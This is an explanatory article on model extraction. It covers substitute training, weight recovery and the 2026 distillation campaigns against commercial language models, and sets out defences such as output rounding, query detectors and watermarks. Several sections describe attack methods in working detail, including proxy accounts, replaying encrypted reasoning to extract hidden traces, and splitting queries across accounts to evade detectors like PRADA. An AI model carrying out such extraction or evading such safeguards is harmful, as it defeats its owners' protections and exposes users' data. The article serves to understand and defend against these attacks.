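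Theorists have since looked at the earlier parts of a transformer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) concerns the weights of *attention*, the step in which a transformer decides which parts of a text are relevant to one another. The paper studies a simplified setting, and its authors expect no immediate practical effect. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) includes a method for rebuilding a complete one-layer transformer if the answers are exact, but commercial models have dozens of layers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) ranks the recovery of weights and architecture among the most technically difficult forms of extraction, and nothing published since suggests that anyone can recover a whole commercial language model from its answers.

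### Training a substitute

Most attackers don't need the original model's weights. They can train a substitute on its answers, which is far easier than recovering the weights. An attacker can also use an early version of the substitute to choose better inputs for the next round, which reduces the total number of queries, as Zhao and colleagues note. For example, if the substitute predicts a 51% chance of congestion in one area and 99% in another, the original's answer for the first area is probably more useful for training because the substitute is less certain there.

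An attacker can rebuild almost any type of model from its answers without knowing the architecture. This is also the basic method in the 2026 campaigns to copy commercial language models. How well it works depends heavily on the data.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured this by training 180 different substitutes for each of three image classifiers. The original models sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and returned only the label. The attacker used either the original training pictures, other real pictures of the same kinds of things, or pictures from an image generator. Against the most accurate of the three originals, one type of substitute achieved the following fidelity:

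| Attacker's pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training pictures | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| Similar real pictures | 73.4% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Artificial pictures | 67.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

The attacker did much better by querying the original with 10,000 similar real pictures than with 45,000 artificial ones. An attacker with only artificial data may also not realise how poor the copy is. The substitute in the bottom right corner of the table agreed with the original on 97.5% of the artificial pictures the attacker had set aside for testing, but on only 74% of real ones.

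Realistic data can also reduce the number of queries, because an attacker can train the copy partly on unlabelled pictures, for instance by using the copy's own predictions as labels. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on the same ten-class task, with an attacker who had all the training pictures but none of the labels. With 250 queries, the copy was 88% accurate, compared with 53% when it was trained only on the pictures labelled by those queries. With 4,000 queries it reached 93.3%, close to the original's 95.8%.

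Copying a model's mistakes is harder than copying its correct answers. Oliynyk and colleagues gave their strongest attacker each original model's training images and architecture. The substitutes reproduced 95–98% of the original models' correct answers but only 21–51% of their mistakes. A copy can therefore have high fidelity mainly because both models are usually right.

A model's mistakes are hard to copy partly because training involves chance. It starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data come out slightly different. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier on the original's answers, and the copies agreed with it on about 93.4% of test pictures. When they used the same starting weights and the same order of examples, agreement rose only to 93.7%. Tiny differences in how the graphics processor did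 its calculations were enough to account for the remaining disagreement. An attacker who needs a perfect match has to solve for the weights instead of training a copy.

### Is the threat overstated?

Much of the early evidence on model extraction came from simple models or favourable conditions. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends a model large numbers of ordinary pictures from the internet, whether or not they relate to the model's task.

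In its original form, the attack worked fairly well. Against five image classifiers, the copies reached between 75% and 97% of the original's accuracy. But Atli and colleagues found several conditions that weakened it:

- The originals and the copies had both started from public models trained on millions of pictures. When the researchers instead trained a traffic-sign classifier from nothing, the original was 91.5% accurate and the copy only 54.5%.
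- Returning only a label hurt the copy badly if there were many possible labels. For a model that recognised 200 species of birds, the copy's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18%. For 43 types of traffic sign, it hardly changed.
- The attacker's pictures often looked nothing like a normal customer's. A filter could detect up to 99% of them, though it did poorly when the model's task was very general.

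These results are a good reason not to assume that anyone with an internet connection can copy any model. But Atli and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows what the model is for can collect suitable data and send queries that look just like a customer's. They conclude that such an attacker could copy a complex model effectively and be "virtually undetectable".

Later results mostly support that conclusion. Oliynyk and colleagues' attacker still reached about 92% fidelity using only labels and similar real pictures. They also revisited models trained from scratch. A substitute that started from a public model and used the original training pictures matched one such model on 92% of test pictures, so training from scratch offers little protection against an attacker with good data. Their attack with artificial pictures was weaker, but it needed only 45,000 queries, while earlier attacks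 of that kind often used millions.

Both sides of this dispute tested image classifiers with a limited number of classes, for which public data and public models are easy to find. The bird classifier suggests that results for ten classes may not carry over to harder tasks. But the disagreement is mostly about attackers who lack suitable data, and a company that runs someone else's model on a live network has that data.

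### What a host vendor can do with the answers

If vendor A's load predictor runs inside a trusted execution environment on vendor B's machine, B has several advantages over the attackers in these experiments.

B has real data from the network where the model runs. It usually also knows which features the model uses, which Jagielski and colleagues note may be hard for an outside attacker to work out. At 24,000 predictions a day, B would have 45,000 answers, the most that Oliynyk and colleagues used, in less than two days. But load readings taken an hour apart in the same areas are very similar, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated pictures. B would probably need several months of answers to cover holidays, storms and equipment failures.

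B may also pay nothing for each query, but this saves little, since a month's 700,000 predictions would have cost $70 at Amazon's 2016 price. The lack of outside monitoring matters more. Unless vendor A's program counts or checks its inputs, B can send it any numbers, including impossible ones such as a negative load, without A knowing. Exact extraction requires that freedom. Even if A keeps the model on its own servers, where it can limit queries or alter the answers, A will see little sign of extraction if the host sends only genuine data.

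For some models, B may hardly need A's answers. An hour after each prediction, B can see the actual load and use it to train its own predictor. Jagielski and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a model's answers add when true labels are available. They used a public collection of 1.3 million correctly labeled pictures to copy a classifier that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their larger copy had the right label among its five best guesses 93.7% of the time when they trained it on the correct labels, and 94.3% when they trained it on the classifier's answers.

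Vendor B has no large supply of correct labels for training a detector of abnormal phone behaviour, because few phones behave abnormally and an operator may never find out for certain which ones did. Vendor A's answers could save B years of investigation, so A has more reason to worry about someone collecting them than it would if correct labels were plentiful.

No published study seems to test the host's position directly. Jagielski and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues gave their attackers suitable data, but for classifying images rather than forecasting or monitoring a network. Atli and colleagues described an attacker much like B but did not run the full experiment. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* did train substitutes for telecoms models, but to fool the originals rather than replace them in a product.

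A direct test would give the attacker several months of real network data and access to a hidden model whose owner can't see the queries. It would then compare the attacker's copy of that model with one trained on the same data without the hidden model's answers. Until someone makes that comparison, it will be hard to tell how much of a host's rival product came from vendor A's model and how much the host could have learned from the network data alone.

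## Large-scale copying of commercial language models

Researchers carried out most of the extractions described so far, usually on models they had trained themselves. In 2026, several owners of large language models and three US government agencies published accounts of competitors extracting models commercially. These are the best-documented cases of extraction outside the laboratory, although nearly all the documentation comes from the models' owners or their government. The competitors allegedly collected the models' answers in bulk and used them to distill the models without permission, but nobody has accused them of recovering the weights.

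### Why the owner often doesn't know who is asking

A language model such as Claude, from the US company Anthropic, runs on servers that its owner or a cloud company controls. The owner can usually monitor the requests but may not know who sent them. For example, a software firm might build a writing assistant on Claude and buy access through an aggregator, a company that sells many models through one interface. Anthropic could then receive a question that identifies the aggregator's account but not the person who typed it. The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes aggregators that automatically obscure details that would identify a user.

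Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Proxy services known as *transfer stations* obtain access elsewhere and resell it to these customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen bank cards, and also use access keys stolen from real customers. One pool of accounts that Anthropic linked to the Chinese company Alibaba also carried requests from two of Alibaba's competitors. Even when a model's owner correctly identifies a proxy account, it may not know which company the requests came from.

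Some of these services save their users' conversations, often without telling them, and sell the logs. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such logs from data vendors and used them for distillation. A buyer of logs never has to query the model, so the owner has no suspicious traffic to detect. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic found out.

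Anthropic also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running a proxy service through a shell company to harvest conversations. Its evidence for the motive is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and leaves out even MiniMax's own. That is suggestive, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

### The accounts of February 2026

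On 12 February, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covered distillation the same month, and Toner (2026) cites it alongside the other two companies' accounts in testimony to the US Senate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed of the three, describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

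| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that fitted its public product plans |

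Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already written. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use these grades to train its own model by rewarding the answers that score well.

A single request of this kind looks harmless, so Anthropic uses classifiers to detect tens of thousands of similar requests that come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and concentrate on one skill. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour.

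Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But the company did not publish the metadata or network addresses, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

### Larger campaigns, and customers' own questions

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them:

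| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total of 16 million. The February total covers an unstated period, so the two figures don't show how fast the practice grew. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 a day per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

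The report also describes a new source of questions, the copying companies' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek reportedly did the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude.

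This gave the companies realistic inputs, which strongly affect the quality of a copy. It also exposed the customers' data, including working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from Chengdu. Anthropic's investigators evidently read some of the forwarded material, and the customers had no way of knowing that a US company was receiving it.

The September report describes these operations in detail but, unlike the February account, does not explain company by company how Anthropic made each attribution.

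### Hidden reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought* or *reasoning trace*, before they answer. When a model solves a programming problem, for example, the trace may record two approaches that failed and why, while the final answer contains only the code that worked. A model trained on the trace can learn how to approach the problem as well as what the solution looks like.

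Providers therefore hide the trace or show only a summary. But the model may need that reasoning later in the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends the trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with each new request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' encrypted reasoning. One of the operators' methods was to take the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to write it out. They did not break the encryption or enter a database. Anthropic describes a similar attack on Claude and attributes it to Moonshot and DeepSeek. Independent researchers had found the weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic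 and Google in early July, and could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report.

The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four each. A limit on requests per account would hardly have affected this activity. OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July.

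OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more, citing security. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also did not disclose how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Outsiders therefore have less reason to rely on this attribution than on any of the others, even though Anthropic independently accuses Moonshot of using the same method.

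### Government warnings and the replies

The US government had already warned about distillation in an April 2026 memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

The September advisory goes further and names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. NSA, CISA and FBI date the activity back to at least late 2024, and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory's executive summary states these conclusions without giving the evidence. Anthropic accuses five of the six companies, which lends the list some support, but the agencies may have relied partly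 on information from Anthropic and other US developers.

China's government has called the accusations "baseless", according to AI CERTs, a training company. Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model. That denial came before the September reports, so it does not address the forwarded customer requests or the hidden reasoning.

A broader defence is that distillation is ordinary practice. The agencies themselves call it a legitimate and useful research technique, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic's own data collection has also been controversial. Fortune's (2026) article on the February accusations notes that the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

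This defence works better for distillation in general than for these campaigns. Developers can legitimately distil their own models, or someone else's with permission, but these campaigns used false identities and stolen bank cards.

It is much harder to tell how much the copying helped. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of, for example, Alibaba's Qwen models with and without Claude's answers in their training data. The accusers also compete with the accused, and Anthropic used its February account to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. Its claims about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation therefore deserve more caution, though these interests aren't a reason to dismiss the logs it describes.

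### How the providers responded

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum usage, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network of accounts to one organisation before acting, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Toner points out that AI companies have to balance such controls against easy access for everyone else.

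OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Sharing this information matters because copiers change targets. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

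OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports an internal test of the company's defences. Automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

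IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* describes OpenAI's new safeguards against distillation. OpenAI trains the model to refuse extraction requests and uses separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs. It also ties each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

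The drop is large, but OpenAI tested its own defences with six attacker models, and people may find methods that those models did not. Even at a 0.2% success rate, an attacker who made a million attempts would succeed about 2,000 times, unless OpenAI blocked the accounts first. The test also covers only hidden reasoning, and anyone with an account can still collect the visible answers.

OpenAI studied how much the hidden reasoning adds by training two versions of one pretrained model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the exact reasoning traces, and the other learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use that a customer normally sees.

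After this first round, the version trained on the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training, this version stayed ahead only when both versions could use the most computing power tested. With less, the version trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concludes that hiding the traces can limit how much hacking ability a copy gains. The results also suggest that a competitor who has only the visible material, but can continue training, may perform nearly as well.

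### What carries over to a small model in another vendor's product

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so copying even a few of its skills may take a great many exchanges. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1.6 million a day. Vendor A's load predictor does only one job, and vendor B receives 24,000 of its predictions a day through normal use. The agencies' warning signs would not help vendor A much, because a mobile network is supposed to request predictions steadily, day and night.

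Anthropic and OpenAI found these campaigns in traffic to services they could monitor, and could then ban accounts or change their safeguards. Vendor A can't easily do either for a load predictor inside B's product.

Vendor A has the advantage of knowing its customer, B, which has signed a contract and can't easily return under a false name after a ban. But vendor A may not know who else receives the predictions. B or the operator could save them and pass them to another company, which could train a substitute without contacting vendor A, much as SenseTime did with purchased conversations.

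Protecting reasoning text has almost no equivalent here, because the load predictor returns 66% without an explanation. The closest thing it might return is a list of the inputs that most influenced the prediction, which vendor A can leave out if the operator doesn't need it.

The copiers' habit of looking for the weakest target is more relevant. If vendor A sells the same load predictor to ten operators and protects it with special hardware at nine of them, a competitor needs access only to the tenth to copy it.

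## Limiting answers, detecting extraction and proving a copy

Even if vendor A hides its model's weights, vendor B can train a substitute on the model's predictions. Vendor A can make each prediction less informative, watch for someone collecting predictions, or mark the model to make a copy recognisable later.

### Returning less information

Many classifiers return a confidence for every label, but an owner can return only the most likely label. This tends to reduce a copy's accuracy more when there are many labels, as with the bird classifier that Atli and colleagues tested. For another of their models, which recognises 256 kinds of object, the copy's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 41.9%. For a model that sorts eye scans into five grades of disease, it fell only from 59.3% to 54.7%. Confidences indicate which other labels are similar to the most likely one, so withholding them removes much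 more information when there are 256 labels than when there are five.

Labels alone still reveal where the model's decision boundaries are. *PRADA* (2018) reports that copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals at most 3 percentage points less often when they were trained on labels alone instead of confidences. The difference was larger for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model. Those made with a copy of the traffic-sign classifier produced the intended wrong answer 35% of the time if the copy had learned from confidences, and 25% if it had learned from labels. Withholding confidences may therefore hinder someone trying to fool the model more than a competitor trying to copy it.

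Returning only labels also makes a model less useful to honest users. An operator that wants to act only on predictions above 90% confidence can't do so without seeing the confidence. Vendor A's load predictor has no label to return, because its output is a number.

Vendor A could round that number, but larger changes in the input reduce the error that rounding causes. If the predictor returns whole percentages and last week's load stays at 80%, raising the current load from 60% to 61% moves the answer from 66 to 67, which suggests a weight of 1 instead of 0.7. Raising the current load from 0% to 100% moves the answer from 24 to 94, which gives a weight of 0.70, with an error of at most 0.01.

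The same trick works on more complicated models. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes an attack on one part of a transformer whose owner rounds every output to four decimal places. With the attack's usual small steps, the recovered weights aligned poorly with the real ones, scoring 0.33. Steps 30 times as large raised the score to 0.92. The test covered a single model and does not show that rounding always fails. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports that researchers had come to regard only one defence, TraintoDefend, as effective against exact recovery of weights, and presents an attack on that one too.

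Rounding does even less against someone who trains a substitute. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding lowered the accuracy of a copied ten-class image classifier from 80.8% to 80.3%. Returning only the few highest confidences lowered that accuracy to 69.6%. A copied digit classifier became more accurate under both restrictions.

### Distorting the answers

An owner can also alter the confidences to mislead a model trained on them. *ADS-C* (2026) presents a method that always returns the correct top label but distorts the other confidences, so users who need only the label lose nothing. The copy's fidelity fell from 49% to 31% on a 100-class task and from 83% to 52% on a ten-class task.

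However, a copier can discard the distorted confidences and train on the labels. *MISLEADER* (2025) shows how much difference this makes by comparing several defences of a 100-class image classifier, including its own. That defence replaces the classifier with three models of different architectures and averages their answers. Training rewards each model for correct answers and penalises it if a simulated copier can imitate it.

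| Defence | Accuracy for honest users | Accuracy of a copy trained on confidences | Accuracy of a copy trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| Random changes to the confidences | 75.2% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| MISLEADER | 78.2% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

(The two copies come from different attacks, with 200 million and 10 million queries, which is why the one with less information can be the better copy.)

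Random changes to the answers made the copy less accurate when the copier used the confidences, but had almost no effect when the copier used labels. MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of both copies because it changes the model itself. Averaging three models also made the answers slightly more accurate, but it takes more computation, which an xApp may not have time for. The copiers in the table used artificial pictures, whereas vendor B has real data. Against copiers with natural pictures, MISLEADER also did better than the other defences, in many cases by more than 5%.

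An owner whose model returns only labels can still try to hinder copying by making some of them wrong. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this by changing 10% of the labels at random, and the attack still worked. The defense also gives honest users one wrong answer in ten, which no operator would accept from a model that steers its traffic.

Most of these defences have also not been tested rigorously. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that researchers have tested defences that alter a language model's output against only a narrow range of attackers. It mentions an adaptive attacker that did much better by giving more weight to the most useful answers.

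### Limiting the number of queries

A limit on queries has to allow the operator's 24,000 predictions a day, so it would not stop vendor B from training a substitute. It would slow exact recovery of the weights, since an attack that needed 3 million queries would take 125 days even if B used its whole allowance. Atli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about commercial services: rate limits and stricter identity checks inconvenience honest customers but only delay a copier.

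### Comparing queries with normal use

PRADA, one of the best-known detectors, measures the distance between each new input from a user and the nearest earlier input from that user that received the same label. An honest user's distances roughly follow a bell curve, while a copier who makes small, calculated changes to a few starting inputs produces many distances of almost the same size, which appear as spikes in the distribution. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA uses a standard statistical test to check how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

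PRADA caught two attacks of this kind on a digit classifier within 140 queries, with no false alarms. It was less reliable on traffic signs. The setting that gave no false alarms missed one attack. A stricter setting caught it but raised many false alarms when a user sent successive pictures of the same sign, as an approaching car would. Hourly load readings from the same area are similar to each other too, so they could also cause false alarms.

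At an intermediate setting, PRADA raised a false alarm in 0.6% of blocks of 50 honest queries. If the rate were the same for vendor A's load predictor, 24,000 queries a day would produce about three false alarms a day, and someone would have to investigate each one or start ignoring them.

Copiers can also avoid the pattern PRADA looks for. The researchers estimate that an attacker who knew how PRADA worked could avoid detection by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries. The attack in *ES Attack* didn't need them, because PRADA flagged none of its 300,000 artificial images.

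Newer detectors compare the queries with the model's training data. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the last 16 or 32 queries from each account and checks whether the model's internal representations of them resemble those of its training examples. If they don't, the account gets random labels. When set to accept 95% of honest queries to a ten-class image classifier, D-ADD missed 0.03% of the copier's queries, compared with 95.5% for PRADA. When the honest users' pictures came from a different collection than the training data, D-ADD missed up to 5.7%.

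The copy's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 12.4%, barely better than guessing, while honest users of that classifier noticed no difference. Across all five classifiers tested, honest users lost at most 0.37 percentage points of accuracy.

### When the queries are real

Mei and colleagues assume that a copier has little real data, reasoning that anyone with plenty could train a good model without copying. That may be true of load prediction, but not of abnormal phone behaviour, because vendor B has hardly any correct labels for it.

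In their own tests, a copier who mixed 5,000 real pictures with unrelated ones got a copy that was 27.5% accurate with the defence on. With no defence, a copy trained only on the answers to the 5,000 real pictures was 70.5% accurate. A copier who sent only real pictures would presumably do about as well with the defence on, because the detector is designed to let such queries through.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives an upper limit on how often a detector can catch a copier. Suppose that a detector may raise a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks, and that in 20% of weeks some honest users behave exactly as the copier would. The detector can then catch the copier in at most 1% ÷ 20% = 5% of weeks, because every setting that catches the copier also catches those honest users. If vendor B saves the predictions it receives in normal operation,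 its traffic looks the same as an honest host's every week. The limit then falls to 1% ÷ 100% = 1%, so the detector would do no better than an alarm that went off at random in 1% of weeks.

### When the queries come from many accounts

A detector that examines one account at a time also fails if the copier uses enough accounts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, reduced PRADA's detection rate to zero by having many clients take turns sending queries, so that none sent enough for the test to start.

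One approach is to detect extraction without relying on accounts. *FlowGuard* (2026) presents a detector for models that protect energy systems from intruders. The detector judges each query by how closely it resembles normal data, regardless of who sent it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing whole batches of traffic with past normal traffic. This can reveal a shift that no single query would, but it doesn't identify who in a flagged batch is responsible.

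Khilar tried to detect groups of accounts acting together from records of chatbot conversations. The method caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, while detectors that looked at single accounts caught almost none. But it also wrongly flagged about 80% of cases in which a few honest accounts were running a standard mathematics test on the model. Vendor A would face a similar problem whenever an operator tested a new version of the load predictor before installing it.

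### Who can run a detector on the host's platform

Vendor A could build the detector into its own program and run both inside a trusted execution environment, since vendor B's software could not be relied on to detect copying by vendor B. The detector would need little memory. PRADA needed 1 to 30 megabytes for each user, and D-ADD can store 64 recent queries in 64 kilobytes. D-ADD added up to 5 milliseconds to each answer, which is acceptable for an hourly prediction but is half the time available in the fastest Open RAN loops.

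Such a program could also refuse impossible inputs, which would hinder exact recovery. According to *PRADA*, blocking works well for an isolated model with a single user, who has no other account to switch to. But the host can restart the program. D-ADD fills each new user's history with training examples to avoid penalizing new users, so a host that restarted the program every few queries could probably be treated as a new user indefinitely.

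The operator could help with a simpler check, because it knows roughly how many predictions its own systems requested. If they requested 24,000 and vendor A's program answered 60,000 queries, vendor B would need to explain the difference. This check would expose extra queries, but it would not show whether vendor B had saved the answers to ordinary ones.

### Marking a model so that its owner can recognise it

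If vendor B later sells a suspiciously good load predictor, vendor A will want to know whether it is a copy.

A *watermark* is a set of secret inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer in an unusual way. The owner picks odd inputs, assigns each an answer that no ordinary model would give, and adds the pairs to the training data. The model memorises them while learning its real task. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it the secret inputs and counts how many of the planted answers it returns. The secret inputs can be numerous, and in *ComMark* (2025) they made up 10% of the training data.

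A *fingerprint* uses quirks that the model already has, so the owner can take one from a model it has already sold. Zhao and colleagues describe several methods. One picks inputs close to the model's dividing lines, where small differences between models show up. Another looks for adversarial examples that fool both the original and its substitutes. A third compares the relationships between a model's answers to different inputs. The weakness is that independently trained models can share quirks, because models for the same task tend to draw their dividing lines in similar places. (Some researchers also use "fingerprint" for planted answers, especially in language models.)

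*Dataset inference* tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. A model usually fits the examples it was trained on slightly better than similar ones it wasn't, and a copy may inherit some of that difference. Vendor A could run the suspect on thousands of hours of its training data and thousands more that it held back. If the average error were 3.0 points on the training data and 3.4 on the rest, and the difference were too large to be chance, the suspect would probably derive at least partly from vendor A's data.

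For a load predictor, this could easily lead to a false accusation. Much of vendor A's training data may come from the operator's network, and the operator may have given the same records to vendor B. A model that B trained honestly on those records would also fit them better.

### A worked ownership test

Suppose vendor A has a model that sorts phone behaviour into ten types. The vendor plants answers to 100 secret inputs, chosen so that an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each answer. It then tests vendor B's model on those inputs and finds 30 matches.

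An unrelated model would match 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Thirty matches is more than six standard deviations above that. The exact chance of 30 or more is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100−k), for k from 30 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k inputs match. This comes to 0.000000024, or about twice in 100 million trials. On paper, that is overwhelming evidence, even though the model gave the "wrong" answer to 70 of the 100 inputs.

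The calculation is invalid if vendor A chose the inputs after seeing vendor B's model. Vendor A could make up answers to 1,000 inputs, try them on B's model, and find about 100 that happened to match. It could then present those 100 as its secret set and have a perfect score against an innocent competitor. To rule this out, vendor A can compute a cryptographic hash of the inputs and answers, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and deposit it with a third party before releasing the model. The deposit also helps if a thief adds a second watermark and claims to be the real owner, because it shows whose watermark came first.

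The 10% rate can also be wrong. Some watermarks use the same planted answer for every input, and unrelated models may favour that answer on unusual inputs. If the true rate is 20%, an innocent model gets 30 or more matches in about one test in 90. If it is 30%, an innocent model gets that many in more than half of tests.

The inputs also have to be independent. If the 100 inputs are ten inputs with ten trivial variations each, matches come in groups of ten, and a model that isn't a copy reaches 30 matches about 7% of the time.

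The owner should therefore measure the rate on many unrelated models. *DeepTracer* (2025) tested numerous marked and unmarked models, then set the dividing line between them at 20% matches. That threshold is specific to the paper's watermark and image classifiers, so Vendor A would have to find its own, preferably using competitors' models for the same task, which may be hard to get.

### Which marks survive

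If vendor B copies the file, the watermark comes with it. B may then change the model, for example by training it further, removing small weights or storing the weights with fewer digits. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) says that ownership watermarks are meant to survive all of these changes, as well as distillation. But *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that further training can weaken or erase a mark even when nobody is trying to remove it, and that merging a marked model with a similar one can hide the mark.

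Distillation is a much harder test, because the substitute starts with fresh weights and learns only from the answers it sees. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that planted answers did not carry over to substitutes in tests on four data sets and several types of model, including ordinary neural networks. The substitutes were accurate and agreed closely with the originals, but in every test they matched the planted answers on 50 secret inputs no more often than chance. The copier had no reason to send those strange inputs, so the substitutes never learned the planted answers.

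The owner can instead hide the mark in the model's ordinary answers, usually by making a language model slightly favor a secret set of words that keeps changing. In *JudgeStealer* (2026), a mark of this type scored 6.9 in the original model, above the 4 needed for detection. It scored −0.2 and −0.3 in two substitutes, which showed no trace of it.

A similar idea worked much better in recommender systems, which rank products or films for a user. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) compares an older watermark, which relies on special sequences of items, with a new one built into how the model ranks everything. After extraction, the older mark's success rate on the strictest test was 0%, because none of its special sequences appeared in the copier's data. The new one still scored 95.9%, even though the substitute had a different architecture, because a copier has to learn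 the mark to get good rankings.

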